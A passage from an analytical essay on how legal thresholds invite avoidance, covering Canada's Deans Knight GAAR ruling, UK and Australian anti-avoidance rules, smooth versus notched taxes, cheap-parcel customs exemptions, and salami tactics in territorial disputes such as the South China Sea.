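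5. Newco and Forbes promised not to issue shares, pay dividends or sign contracts for Forbes without Matco's consent, and to use Forbes only for a venture that Matco would propose.
6. In March 2009 Forbes, now renamed Deans Knight, raised over C$100 million from the public to invest in corporate debt. It set nearly C$65 million of the old deductions against the income.

The lawyers had studied the definition of control closely. An agreement that all shareholders sign can itself give someone control, so Matco's managing director bought 100 shares in Forbes through a holding company that didn't sign it.

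Both sides accepted that nobody had acquired control as the law defined it. At the Supreme Court, the company no longer disputed the tax benefit or the tax purpose, so the court had to decide only the question of abuse. It ruled against the company, seven to one.

Justice Rowe, for the majority, distinguished the reason for a provision from the means of carrying it out. Share ownership was only the means, and the reason was to stop outsiders from acquiring a company to use its losses against the profits of a different business. Deans Knight had new assets, new shareholders and a new business, and its contract with Matco had given Matco the powers of a majority owner. Deans Knight could have refused Matco's venture, but only by giving up the C$800,000 when it badly needed cash.

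Justice Côté, dissenting, argued that Parliament had deliberately chosen a test of share ownership, although it used a broader test of practical control elsewhere in the Act. She reasoned that legislators who leave a foreseeable gap open probably intend to do so. She also relied on the trial judge's finding that the company had remained free to make its own decisions.

The majority answered that a test based on shares gives certainty to most buyers, who aren't trying to avoid tax. This is convincing, because Parliament can want a simple test for ordinary deals without wanting to reward people who design a deal around it. The drawback is that a lawyer can no longer tell a client that a 35% stake is safe just because it is below 50%, at least if contracts give the client the powers that the missing shares would have carried.

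After the ruling, the law firm BLG (2023), which had acted for one of the outside groups in the case, urged the government to reconsider its amendments, arguing that the existing rule already worked, but Parliament passed them. Mondaq reports that in April 2025 the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the use of the GAAR against another trade in tax losses, in *Total Energy Services*.

### The United Kingdom's double reasonableness test

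Britain chose a narrower rule, aimed only at abusive schemes, which a study group led by the barrister Graham Aaronson had recommended in 2011, according to guidance from the tax authority, HMRC (2018). Under the *Finance Act 2013*, the rule applies only if getting a tax advantage is one of the main purposes of an arrangement and the arrangement is abusive. An arrangement is abusive only if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action".

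Lawyers call this the *double reasonableness* test. A judge who thinks a scheme unreasonable must still let it stand if someone else could reasonably defend it. Judges must consider whether the results fit the policy of the tax provisions, whether any steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the aim was to exploit a shortcoming in the law. If HMRC had accepted a practice when it was used, that counts in the taxpayer's favour.

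HMRC can't enforce its adjustment until it has followed a procedure that normally involves an advisory panel. The panel gives an opinion on whether it was reasonable to enter into the arrangement and carry it out. The opinion doesn't bind a court, but judges must take it into account, even if it concerned someone else's equivalent scheme. A taxpayer who loses can owe a penalty of 60% of the tax advantage.

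According to HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026), the panel found it unreasonable both to enter into and to carry out a disguised remuneration scheme. In such schemes, employers typically pay staff in forms meant to avoid tax on wages.

The GAAR panel doesn't always side with HMRC. Taxation's *Has the GAAR panel reached the limit of its powers* reports a case about a tax on companies with few owners, which applies when they lend money to those owners and the loan is still unpaid more than nine months after the year end. The panel found that the taxpayer's method of avoiding the tax went against the policy of the law and exploited a shortcoming in it, but was still a reasonable course of action.

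### Australia's dominant-purpose test

Australia's rule, Part IVA of the Income Tax Assessment Act 1936, dates from 1981 and depends much more on purpose. It applies if a reasonable observer would conclude that someone, such as the taxpayer or an adviser, took part in a scheme for the sole or dominant purpose of getting the taxpayer a tax benefit. The Act has no separate test of abuse, but it protects some benefits that come from choices the tax law expressly offers.

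Judges infer the purpose from eight matters listed in the Act, including the timing of the scheme, the difference between its form and its substance, and the changes in the parties' finances. They don't need evidence of what anyone was thinking. This avoids much of the difficulty in the Penrods' case, where the tax depended on one man's private intentions.

In *Commissioner of Taxation v Hart* (2004), a couple had borrowed money for a home and a rental property. Only the interest on the rental part was deductible. The loan directed all their repayments to the home part, so unpaid interest built up on the rental part and increased their deductions. The couple borrowed to own two houses, but the High Court of Australia found that the dominant purpose of arranging the loan this way was to save tax.

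To identify a tax benefit, a court compares what happened with what would or might reasonably have happened otherwise. Some taxpayers used to win by arguing that they would have abandoned the deal rather than pay the tax. Since 2013, courts have had to ignore tax when they imagine the alternative.

The comparison mattered in the High Court's *PepsiCo* ruling of August 2025. An Australian bottler bought drink concentrate and could use PepsiCo's brands without paying a separate royalty. The tax office relied partly on the diverted profits tax, which is in Part IVA and has its own purpose test. PepsiCo won four to three because the majority did not accept that the parties would otherwise have agreed on a royalty. Earlier that year, in *Merchant*, a federal appeal court upheld the use of Part IVA against the founder of the surfwear company Billabong. His family trust had sold shares to his own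 pension fund, creating a loss to set against a large gain.

| | Canada | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Tax benefit is one of the main purposes | Tax advantage is one of the main purposes | Tax benefit is the sole or dominant purpose |
| Further test | Misuse or abuse of the law | No one could reasonably call it reasonable | No separate test |
| Burden of proof | Taxpayer on benefit and purpose, government on abuse | HMRC | Taxpayer |
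| Usual penalty | 25%, with exceptions | 60% | 50%, or 25% if the taxpayer's position was reasonably arguable |

### Why legislators keep a standard behind the rules

The legal economist Louis Kaplow, in *Rules versus Standards* (1992), treats the choice mainly as a question of when to work out the content of the law. Legislators do this before anyone acts if they write a rule, whereas a standard leaves it to judges afterwards. Suppose a rule costs F to design and r each time someone applies it, and a standard costs s each time, where s is larger than r. For n cases, the rule is cheaper when F + rn < sn, or

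n > F / (s − r).

If designing the rule costs $1 million, and each case costs $1,000 under the rule and $21,000 under the standard, the rule pays for itself after 50 cases. Companies change hands often, so it makes sense to define control in advance. The exact combination of steps in *Deans Knight* may never occur again, so Parliament would waste its time writing a provision about it.

This calculation treats the number of cases as fixed, but taxpayers can change that number. In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), the tax scholar David Weisbach points out that a simple rule may give the wrong result for a rare transaction, and that the transaction won't stay rare once planners notice. A GAAR lets legislators keep the rule simple instead of continually adding provisions to cover every such case in advance.

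A GAAR also makes searching for gaps less profitable. Weisbach regards that search as mostly waste, because it uses skilled people's time to move money around without producing anything. The effect depends on both the penalty and the chance of losing. The tax at stake in *Deans Knight* was about C$21.6 million, according to a statement by Deans Knight Income Corporation (2023), and Newco received about C$3.8 million for the deal. Ignoring fees and interest, and treating the buyers as one party, the scheme was worth trying with at least an 18% chance of success. A penalty of 25% of the tax would have raised that break-even chance to 34%, and a penalty of 60% would have raised it to 48%.

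John Braithwaite, who studies regulation, argues in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that precise rules give more certainty than standards when the conduct is simple and stable and little money is at stake, but not when it is complex and changing and large sums depend on it. In those complex fields, he says, every new rule interacts with the old ones, and well-advised people exploit the inconsistencies. He recommends a binding principle there, with rules as examples of how it applies.

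Canada's experience before 1988 fits Braithwaite's account of rules. The case for principles is weaker, because experts often disagree about how to apply them. In *Deans Knight*, the trial judge found no abuse, three appeal judges found abuse, and the Supreme Court was divided.

### Evidence that GAARs reduce avoidance

There is little evidence on how well general anti-avoidance rules work. *Modernizing and Strengthening the General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, a 2022 consultation paper by the Government of Canada, calls the country's rule "reasonably effective", but the same government enforces the rule.

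*Tax Planning by Multinational Firms* (2017), an OECD study by Johansson, Skeie and colleagues, used about 1.2 million observations of company accounts from 46 countries. It found that multinationals shifted less profit out of countries with strong anti-avoidance rules, and that such rules raised firms' compliance costs. But it measured several kinds of rule together, such as GAARs and limits on interest deductions, so its results don't isolate the effect of a GAAR. Countries that adopt strict rules may also have better tax inspectors, which could explain some of the difference in profit shifting.

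Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* describes the British rule as an overarching deterrent. The number of court cases is little help in judging whether the rule deters avoidance, because there would also be few cases if officials hardly ever used it.

Prices might be more informative. Each dollar of deductions that Deans Knight used was worth about 33 cents in tax, yet Forbes expected to get only about four cents for it. Part of that discount may have reflected the risk of a GAAR challenge, which the company's prospectus mentioned to investors. But Forbes also had only six months of cash left and few possible buyers, so the causes can't be separated using one sale. Comparing many such sales before and after Canada introduced its penalty could be a useful test.

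### The rule-of-law objection

Like the businesses that opposed the *Liberty Global* ruling, critics of GAARs complain of uncertainty. They also argue that if a legislature wants more tax from people who obeyed the law as written, it should pass a clearer provision. Côté warned of "unbounded judicial discretion".

Rowe replied that the Canadian rule affects only a small share of transactions, mostly by sophisticated parties who can judge the risk. That reasoning is fair to Deans Knight, which had warned its own investors, but less fair to a couple like the Harts, who took out a loan that their lender had designed and marketed.

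The burden of proof gives taxpayers some protection in Canada and Britain. In Canada the government must prove abuse, and the abuse must be clear. In Britain HMRC must prove that the arrangement was abusive and that its own adjustment is just and reasonable. Australian taxpayers have to show that their assessment is wrong, so the objection is stronger there.

Britain's panel brings in people from outside the tax authority, HMRC, but HMRC's commissioners appoint them, according to the official page *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel*. The panel also approves the guidance that courts must consider. Its opinions can gradually make the standard more predictable, but HMRC publishes them only when it can conceal the taxpayer's identity, according to its *Tax avoidance* (2017). When a published opinion favours the taxpayer, other tax planners can also copy the arrangement.

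Canadian and Australian officials will rule in advance on whether the GAAR applies to a proposed transaction, which gives more certainty to taxpayers who describe it fully and are willing to wait. HMRC has no general clearance procedure for its GAAR, so British taxpayers rely more on the test being narrow.

That narrowness also protects aggressive planners. Under the double reasonableness test, Deans Knight could have pointed out that an experienced tax judge and a Supreme Court justice had both found no abuse. Both judges applied a different test, but their conclusions would have made it harder to argue that nobody could reasonably defend the scheme.

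## Removing the threshold instead of policing it

Counting rules, splitting offences and anti-avoidance rules all leave the threshold in place and target people who stay under it. Many economists would rather change what happens at the threshold. People split or shrink a transaction because their costs jump when they cross the threshold. If costs rise smoothly with size, people gain almost nothing by stopping just short, and officials no longer have to prove why someone did.

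### Jumps and smooth charges

Economists call a threshold a *notch* if the whole bill jumps there, and a *kink* if only the rate on further amounts goes up. Britain's tax on house purchases, stamp duty land tax, had notches until December 2014, because buyers paid a single rate, set by the price, on the full amount. In an example from Hilber (2012), the buyer of a £250,000 house owed 1%, or £2,500. If the price was £1 higher, the buyer owed 3%, or £7,500.

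Since the reform, each rate has applied only to the part of the price within its band. According to the University of Sheffield's *The UK housing market and stamp duty reform*, the initial rates were 0% on the first £125,000, 2% on the next £125,000, and 5% on the part between £250,000 and £925,000.

| Price | Tax before the reform | Tax after it |
|---|---|---|
| £250,000 | £2,500 | £2,500 |
| £250,001 | £7,500 | £2,500 |
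| £260,000 | £7,800 | £3,000 |
| £300,000 | £9,000 | £5,000 |

Suppose a buyer and seller had agreed on £252,000. Under the old tax, they could cut the price to £250,000 and save £5,060 in tax. The buyer could then pay the seller £3,000 for the curtains, which would leave both better off. Under the new tax, the same price cut saves £100 in tax.

A smooth charge can still reward splitting, however. Here is what the landowner from the section on tax courts, who sold one site as three plots, would owe under his country's tax (the first row) and three alternatives:

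| Tax on each sale | One sale for $270,000 | Three sales for $90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the whole price, if it exceeds $100,000 | $54,000 | $0 |
| 20% of the part above $100,000 | $34,000 | $0 |
| 20% of the whole price, however low | $54,000 | $54,000 |
| $5,000, whatever the price | $5,000 | $15,000 |

Taxing only the excess removes the jump at $100,000, but the owner still gets a new allowance with every sale. If T(x) is the charge on an act of size x, splitting never saves money as long as

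T(a) + T(b) ≥ T(a + b), for all amounts a and b.

A single rate from the first dollar meets this condition, and so does a fixed fee per sale, which makes splitting more expensive. A tax with an allowance for each sale does not, so it still needs an aggregation rule. Income tax avoids most of this problem by giving each person one allowance for the whole year, which is itself a form of aggregation.

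### What happened when Britain and Pakistan removed jumps

Under the old British tax, very few homes sold at prices just above the thresholds. *The impact of the reforms to the taxation of property transactions* (OBR, 2014), a note by the official budget forecaster, calls these price ranges "dead zones". *Housing market responses to transaction taxes* (Best and Kleven, 2018) used records of all UK property sales from 2004 to 2012 and found that the tax greatly distorted prices, the number of sales and their timing.

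Scotland replaced the British tax with a smooth tax of its own in April 2015. In *Limiting the distortionary effects of transaction taxes*, Borbely (2021) studied about 716,000 Scottish home sales from 2012 to 2017. He measured bunching much as researchers do for public contracts, and allowed for people's preference for round prices. Under the old tax, the £5,000 band just below the £250,000 threshold contained about 2.5 times as many sales as he would have expected without the jump in tax. For the £500,000 and £1 million thresholds, the figure was about 2.8.

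Under the smooth tax, Borbely found no bunching at two of the four thresholds he examined. The best comparison is at £250,000, because it was a threshold under both taxes and any preference for round numbers would apply under both. Bunching there fell by more than four-fifths. He found substantial bunching at £750,000, but the tax is unlikely to be the main reason. The rate on each further pound rises only from 10% to 12% there, whereas at £325,000 it doubles from 5% to 10% and he found no bunching.

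The British reform was also a tax cut, so it doesn't show that a government can smooth rates without losing revenue. *Homebuyers save hundreds of millions from stamp duty reform*, a government announcement, put the saving to buyers at £657 million in the first year. The government could have chosen smooth rates that raised as much as before. It would also have recovered some of the revenue lost to the jumps, a loss Borbely estimates at nearly £12 million a year in Scotland alone. Temporary higher thresholds expired in April 2025, according to Tax Policy Associates (2026), but buyers still pay each rate only on the part of the price that falls within its band.

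Pakistan's income tax had many more jumps. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) analysed about a million tax returns a year from 2006 to 2008, when each rate applied to a person's whole income. A self-employed man whose income rose just past 300,000 rupees owed about 7,500 rupees more in tax, so he had to earn at least that much extra to be as well off as someone at the threshold. Among self-employed people who did not report their income in round thousands, the excess number of taxpayers just below the middle thresholds was mostly 1.6 to 4.4 times the number expected at that income level.

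People whose incomes fell just above a threshold would have kept more money by earning less, yet between 50% and 80% of the self-employed among them, and about 90% of the wage earners, stayed there. Kleven and Waseem think many of them did not understand the tax.

They also estimated how people would respond to ordinary changes in tax rates if nothing kept them from adjusting. If the self-employed could keep 10% more of each additional rupee, their incomes would rise by only about 1% to 3%. This is good evidence for the economists' case because it means the jumps in tax caused most of the bunching, and the same people would have reacted much less to a tax that rose smoothly.

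In 2008 Pakistan let wage earners choose an alternative tax calculation without jumps. Bunching disappeared at the old thresholds, apart from a small excess at 500,000 rupees. The new kinks produced no statistically significant bunching, although the tax rate on extra income was as high as 60% at some of them.

Even a smooth threshold can affect people who misunderstand it. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, a study of South African tax records, reports that people and firms seem to treat the income at which tax begins as if their tax bill jumped there.

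### Exemptions for cheap imports

Customs authorities often exempt cheap goods from duty because collecting it on a €10 toy can cost more than it brings in. The European Union used to exempt consignments worth up to €150, and the United States those worth up to $800. A European importer could avoid duty by having the seller split a €400 order into three parcels, or by declaring a €200 coat as worth €140. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/382* (2026), which abolished the European exemption, says the exemption led to "systematic abuse" through both methods.

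An aggregation rule could deal with the three parcels but not the falsely priced coat, for the same reason that it can't correct a town's low estimate of a contract. Charging duty from the first euro would help with both. Splitting would save nothing, and at a 12% duty the false price would save €7.20 instead of €24, leaving the importer a much weaker reason to lie.

Most cheap parcels were probably not split from larger shipments. The number arriving in the US rose from 134 million in 2015 to more than 1.36 billion in 2024, according to Journal du Net's *Fin de l'exemption douanière "de minimis" pour les petits colis aux Etats-Unis* (2026), and many of them came from Chinese shopping sites such as Temu and Shein. These sellers could legitimately claim the exemption by posting a $15 dress straight to the customer, while a shop that imported a thousand of the same dresses in one container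 had to pay duty.

The United States suspended its exemption in February 2025, but restored it within days because the postal system could not process the parcels. It suspended the exemption again on 2 May for goods from mainland China and Hong Kong, and extended the suspension to all countries on 29 August, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency. NDTV Profit's *US Court Backs Trump's Move To End Duty-Free Treatment For Low-Value Imports* (2026) reports that a US trade court upheld the President's power to suspend the exemption in August 2026. Congress had already voted to end the exemption from July 2027. Private gifts worth less than $100 remain exempt, so senders have a reason to label goods as gifts.

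The Trump administration estimated that the exemption cost more than $10.8 billion in revenue in 2024. US customs said that suspending it had raised just over $1 billion by the end of 2025, according to Báo Gia Lai (2026), a Vietnamese newspaper. The two figures cover different periods, since the suspension applied to most countries for only four months of 2025. The estimate would also be too high if it assumed that people would keep ordering the same parcels once they had to pay duty.

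The EU is replacing its exemption in two stages because its computer systems can't yet calculate the ordinary duty on so many small parcels. From July 2026 to July 2028, most parcels worth up to €150 carry a flat duty of €3 for each type of product. The duty on five T-shirts is €3, while the duty on three T-shirts and a watch is €6 (European Commission, 2026). According to the Council of the EU's *EU action on the influx of small parcels*, ordinary duties will apply from the first euro once a new customs data system is ready, which the Council expects in 2028.

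The flat duty discourages people from splitting small orders, since the duty on five T-shirts sent in five parcels is €15. But the amount owed still jumps at €150. Suppose the ordinary duty on shirts is 12%. An importer owes €36 on a single parcel of shirts worth €300, but only €6 if he can pass it off as two separate orders of €150. Charging ordinary duties from the first euro would remove that saving.

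*Cheap Chinese parcels to the Netherlands fall 46% after EU levy* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that parcel arrivals in the Netherlands in July and August were 46% lower than in the previous six months. Belgium recorded a fall of 53% over a year, according to the news site MixNews (2026), which adds that Dutch customs suspect many companies now import in bulk and store the goods inside the EU. If so, imports of these goods have fallen less than parcel numbers. The switch to bulk may still be an improvement, because companies that import in bulk pay ordinary duty and customs officers can inspect one large shipment more easily than a thousand small ones.

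In Cyprus, parcels fell by 30% to 35%, but the average number of product types in each rose from one or two to four or five. Cyprus Mail's *Non-EU parcel volumes drop 35 per cent as Cypriot shoppers adapt* (2026) reports that the customs department concluded the volume of goods had hardly changed. The figures don't fit together well, since even an increase from two product types to four would mean about 30% more declared product types in total. They do suggest that shoppers are combining orders, although the duty gives them little reason to combine different products. A T-shirt and a watch cost €6 in duty whether they arrive together or separately. Shoppers may be saving on postage, or may think the charge applies to each parcel.

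The EU added a €2 handling charge on 1 November, according to Post & Parcel's *ParcelHero* (2026), so later figures will reflect both charges. Parcel counts also don't show how much splitting or undervaluing has stopped. To measure that, customs officers would need to compare declared values with the prices customers paid, and look for several parcels from one seller to the same address.

### Duties and harms that don't come in small amounts

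Some duties, such as notifying a merger or filing a tax return, are all-or-nothing. The small excess that remained in Pakistan at 500,000 rupees illustrates this. The reform had removed the jump in tax there, but wage earners with simple affairs still had to start filing a return above that income. A legislature can make such a step smaller, for example by requiring only a short form for medium-sized mergers, but firms then have two thresholds to stay under.

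The government could instead require a report on every cash transaction, but the important reports might then be hard to find. Suppose an office receives 1,000 cash reports a month, ten of which concern crimes, and has time to read them all. If the government abolishes the reporting threshold, the office might receive 100,000 reports a month, of which 50 concern crimes. If it read 1,000 of them at random, it would find one crime every two months on average, instead of ten every month.

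Software could pick out the most suspicious reports. This would in effect bring back a threshold, but customers couldn't see it and so couldn't easily stay under it. The drawback is that the government would hold a record of everybody's cash transactions, including those of the many people who have done nothing wrong.

A smooth charge also doesn't limit the total. If a government charges for every hectare of peat bog that developers dig up, a rich enough developer can pay for all of it. This is acceptable where the payment can make up for the damage, but not where the damage becomes irreversible past some point. In that case, the government needs a cap on the total, such as a budget that every act draws down.

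For other harms, even one small act is too much. The aim with fentanyl, for example, is to keep all of it out, so a complete ban works better than a duty. A ban also gives smugglers no permitted amount to stay under, although they may still divide a shipment to make it harder to find, or to lose less when customs officers seize a parcel.

Finally, a charge needs a common unit. Copying a customer list and emailing a stranger share no unit, and the harm comes from combining them. A charge on emails high enough to prevent a leak would also fall on every employee who sends an ordinary email.

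## Territorial encroachment in small steps

A tax office or customs service can change its rules and enforce them. But a state losing land to a neighbour a little at a time usually has no court or police force that can stop the neighbour, so it must decide at each step whether to resist.

*Salami tactics* means taking a large gain from an opponent in steps too small to provoke resistance. In *Salami Tactics* (2021), the political scientist Richard Maass traces the name to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed in the late 1940s that he had cut his rivals off like slices of salami. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that a child must have invented the method. A child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank and puts his feet in. If nobody objects, he stands up, since no more of him is in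 the water than before. He wades a little deeper whenever his parents hesitate, and soon they are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

States can do the same because no government can spell out its commitments in full. A country that promises to defend its border won't start a war if a few drunken soldiers wander across. Its commitment therefore has a threshold below which it doesn't operate, and often nobody knows exactly where that is. According to Schelling, an opponent can find out by stopping a convoy or flying over a border, and calling it an accident if anyone objects. If nobody does, the opponent carries on or goes further, and after a while it appears to have a right to intrude.

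### A territory in ten slices

Suppose a territory is worth 100 to its defender and consists of ten slices worth 10 each. A fight does the defender 15 worth of harm and always recovers whatever the challenger has just taken. If the challenger seizes the whole territory at once, the defender fights, because losing 15 is better than losing 100. If the challenger takes only one slice, the defender concedes, because fighting would do more harm than losing a slice worth 10. A defender that reasons this way about each slice in turn loses the whole territory.

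Considering the whole series helps the defender only if one fight can end it. If the challenger will come back for the next slice even after a fight, the defender needs ten fights, for a total loss of 150, which is more than it would lose by giving up the territory. If a single fight would end the series, the defender should fight over the first slice, provided it knows that more attempts will follow.

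Usually it doesn't know. Let q be the chance that the challenger will try for another slice. If the defender concedes now and fights next time, it expects to lose 10 + 15q, whereas fighting now costs 15. Fighting now is better only if

10 + 15q > 15, or q > 1/3.

A challenger can therefore take everything if, after each slice, it persuades the defender that the chance of another slice is below one in three. In September 1938 Hitler called the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, his last territorial claim in Europe, but he occupied Prague six months later.

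The defender can change these numbers in advance. It can publicly promise to fight, so that conceding also damages its reputation. It can station a *tripwire*, a force that is too small to stop an attack but whose loss its government could hardly ignore. Or it can plan a proportionate response to each slice, such as taking something of equal value from the challenger.

| Defender's preparation | Loss if it concedes one slice | Loss if it responds | Choice |
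|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 15 | Concedes |
| Promise to fight, which costs 6 in reputation to break | 16 | 15 | Fights |
| Tripwire, whose loss would cost a further 20 to leave unanswered | 30 | 15 | Fights |
| Plan to take something worth 10 in return, at a cost of 4 | 10 | 4 | Takes it |

A challenger that foresees a fight won't start if it would lose more in the fight than the slice is worth, but it may take thinner slices instead. If each is worth 5, the defender loses only 11 in total by breaking its promise, so it concedes again. The tripwire still works against thin slices, but only where there are soldiers. A proportionate response also works against them if the defender's loss from responding shrinks with the slices, but the defender needs something worth taking in return, and the challenger may retaliate. If the defender loses 4 by imposing sanctions, it recovers nothing, so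 sanctions make sense only if they discourage later seizures.

Schelling adds that a reputation for occasional, unpredictable overreaction may help a country that can't place tripwires everywhere. If a challenger would gain 10 by taking a slice of territory without a fight, but would lose 40 and gain nothing if there were one, a one-in-five chance of a fight is enough to reduce its expected gain to zero. But the defender must sometimes carry out the threat, and lose 15 to keep something worth 10.

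### How often states seize small territories

States usually take land from each other through small seizures. The political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state seized territory, and 13 in which a threat persuaded the owner to hand it over, as The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reported. Such a seizure is called a *fait accompli*, a limited gain that the taker hopes the victim will accept rather than escalate. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman (2018) compares the method to grabbing a man's wallet and betting that he won't attack to get it back.

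In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) finds that before 1945 conquerors often started a war and then occupied large territories. Since then they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid war, increasingly choosing places with few people and no garrison. His latest dataset contains 175 attempts at conquest from 1918 to 2024, according to *Dan Altman* (Dickey Center 2026), a notice of his new book.

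Islands seem especially easy to take. Of the 36 island seizures that Altman counted since 1918, only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands led to war, and no third country ever fired a shot to defend the victim. States presumably choose islands whose owners seem unlikely to fight, so these figures don't show that any given island is safe to seize. Seizures of territory in general are riskier. US Army War College Press' *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* describes them as frequently resulting in armed conflict, and in his book Altman attributes many of the wars since 1945 to miscalculated seizures.

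The figures also count single seizures rather than series, so a defender can't use them to estimate how likely a second seizure is. Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that seizures often result from officers' career ambitions, and that states often seize land to be seen seizing it. If a colonel takes a hill to impress his superiors, there may be no plan to take the next one, and a defender that treats the hill as the first step toward taking a province could start a needless war.

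### Florida and Crimea

Maass uses a formal model to work out when salami tactics are attractive. The defender concedes when resistance would cost more than the present and future losses it can expect to prevent. In symbols, this means

r > v(i + x),

where r is the cost of resisting, v the chance that resistance succeeds, i the value of the slice and x the further losses the defender fears. With r at 15 and i at 10, a defender with an even chance of success should fight only if x is above 20. Challengers therefore try to make resistance costly, make the seizure hard to reverse and calm fears of another one. Maass adds two conditions on the challenger's side, that the seizure is cheap and that it promises further gains.

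The United States took Florida from Spain in small steps. In 1810 President Madison sent an agent to encourage a revolt in West Florida. Rebels captured the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge that September, and a month later Madison annexed the district. American forces took Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson seized almost every remaining Spanish fort, and President Monroe claimed that Jackson had exceeded his orders. Spain was losing its South American colonies, and the European powers had agreed not to help it. The American negotiator, John Quincy Adams, warned that Spain would soon have nothing left in Florida to cede. Spain ceded Florida in 1819 in return for a fixed border further west. Adams tried to move that border six years later.

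Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 followed a similar pattern. Soldiers in unmarked uniforms took the parliament, airports and military bases within days, while President Putin said they were local self-defence groups. The United States ruled out a military response and imposed sanctions together with the European Union. Russia's prime minister put the cost of the sanctions at more than $100 billion by the end of 2015, but Russia kept Crimea. Maass infers that Putin probably expected some punishment and thought Crimea was worth it.

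Maass chose both cases because they fit his model, so they illustrate the conditions but don't test them. Russia also went beyond small steps with its next major move, the far larger invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and this time Ukraine fought. Inkstick Media's *Beneath the State* notes how soon the invasion followed the article.

Altman thinks tripwires are often the best deterrent and cites the Western troops in West Berlin. *Credible Commitments*, a set of teaching notes, explains why the city needed such a deterrent. After some border clashes, the Soviet side could have moved in a Red Army division to keep things calm, then cut the corridor to West Berlin in the name of sovereignty. East Germany could then have offered to supply the city. Maass instead prefers forces that can slow or stop a seizure, because a tripwire depends on someone's willingness to start a war afterwards. His advice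 seems better where the defender has the resources to follow it, since it leaves the decision to escalate with the attacker. A remote reef, however, may have room only for a tripwire.

### Reefs and shoals in the South China Sea

The Spratly Islands are islets and reefs, many under water at high tide. China, Taiwan, Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei each claim some or all of them. China occupied its first six reefs there in 1988 and killed 64 Vietnamese sailors in a clash over one of them. In early 1995 the Philippines discovered Chinese huts on stilts at Mischief Reef, about 240 kilometres from the Philippine island of Palawan. China called the huts shelters for fishermen, but by 1999 it had put up concrete buildings there.

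That year the Philippines ran an old landing ship, the *Sierra Madre*, aground on Second Thomas Shoal, near Mischief Reef, and put a few marines on board. The ship was itself a fait accompli, but it also worked as a tripwire, because it remained a commissioned naval vessel and a 1951 treaty commits the United States to act if anyone attacks Philippine forces or public vessels in the Pacific.

In 2002 China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) declared that they would exercise restraint, including by not settling people on uninhabited reefs. The declaration did not specifically mention enlarging reefs that a country already held. From late 2013 China enlarged all seven of the reefs it held in the Spratlys, using dredged sand to create about 1,300 hectares of land. President Xi said in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the islands. They now have three military-grade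 runways.

Once China had created the islands, only an attack could undo the change. In January 2017 Rex Tillerson, about to become US secretary of state, said China would have to stop building and would not be allowed access to the islands. Altman cites this as an example of relying too much on threats. China had already finished most of the construction, and it kept the islands.

Scarborough Shoal, further north, had no garrison. In 2012 Philippine and Chinese ships faced each other there for about two months. The Philippines withdrew its ships, believing both sides had agreed to leave, but Chinese vessels stayed and have controlled the shoal since. A tribunal ruled in 2016 that China's claim to historic rights across most of the sea had no legal basis. China rejected the ruling, and the tribunal could not enforce it.

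At Second Thomas Shoal, Chinese coastguards blocked, rammed and fired water cannon at the boats supplying a Philippine ship grounded there, instead of storming the ship itself. Schelling describes the same method in landlords who turn off the water and electricity rather than carry a tenant out. In May 2024 President Marcos of the Philippines said that deliberately killing a Filipino would come very close to an act of war. On 17 June Chinese coastguards with knives and axes boarded Philippine boats, and a sailor lost his thumb. A senior Philippine official first said that it was probably a misunderstanding or an accident, but the government later decided that it had been deliberate. Nobody had died, so China had stayed just below Marcos's line. In July the two countries agreed on an arrangement for supplying the ship.

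China took control of the empty shoal without losing any ships or men, while the Philippines still held the garrisoned one 25 years after the grounding. This contrast fits Altman's finding about undefended places, though two shoals can't prove that tripwires work. He also warns that China could seize Spratly outposts without firing a shot when bad weather keeps their occupants away.

In September 2025 China declared a nature reserve at Scarborough Shoal, which gives its coastguard a new reason to expel Filipino fishermen. China and ASEAN had set 2026 as the target for finishing a code of conduct for the South China Sea. To prevent further encroachment in small steps, a code would need to record what stands on each reef at a fixed date, so that later additions could be measured against that record.

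### Composite acts and armed attacks

International law also has a form of aggregation rule. Article 15 of the articles on state responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, covers a series of acts or omissions "defined in aggregate as wrongful". The breach occurs once an act and the earlier ones together are enough to make up the wrong, and it then extends back to the first act. If a state's seventh act completes the breach, the state is responsible for the whole period since the first. The article sets no threshold or lookback window, since both depend on the obligation in question.

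Lawyers disagree about which obligations it covers. The Commission's commentary gives examples that are systematic by definition, such as genocide and apartheid. Just Security's 2026 article *Aggregating Illegality* argues for a wider reading, noting that tribunals have also applied the idea to creeping expropriation, in which a government gradually deprives an investor of property. This is good evidence that lawyers can add acts together outside the Commission's examples, but it doesn't show that every obligation works this way.

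Occupying another state's reef is already unlawful, however small the reef, so counting several such acts together matters mainly for how the victim may respond. A state may use force in self-defence only after an "armed attack", which the International Court of Justice treats as graver than a minor use of force. Under the *accumulation-of-events doctrine*, several smaller attacks can together amount to an armed attack.

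The Court has considered in three cases whether smaller attacks added up to an armed attack, and has never found that they did. In *Nicaragua* (1986) it asked whether raids into Honduras and Costa Rica might count "singly or collectively", but had too little information to decide. In *Oil Platforms* (2003) the United States justified destroying Iranian platforms by citing a series of incidents, including a missile strike on one ship and a mine that damaged another. The Court held that the incidents, even taken together, did not amount to an armed attack. In *Armed Activities* (2005) Uganda cited a series of raids from Congo. The Court found that the raids could not be attributed to Congo, and added that Uganda's seizure of towns and airports hundreds of kilometres from the border did not seem proportionate.

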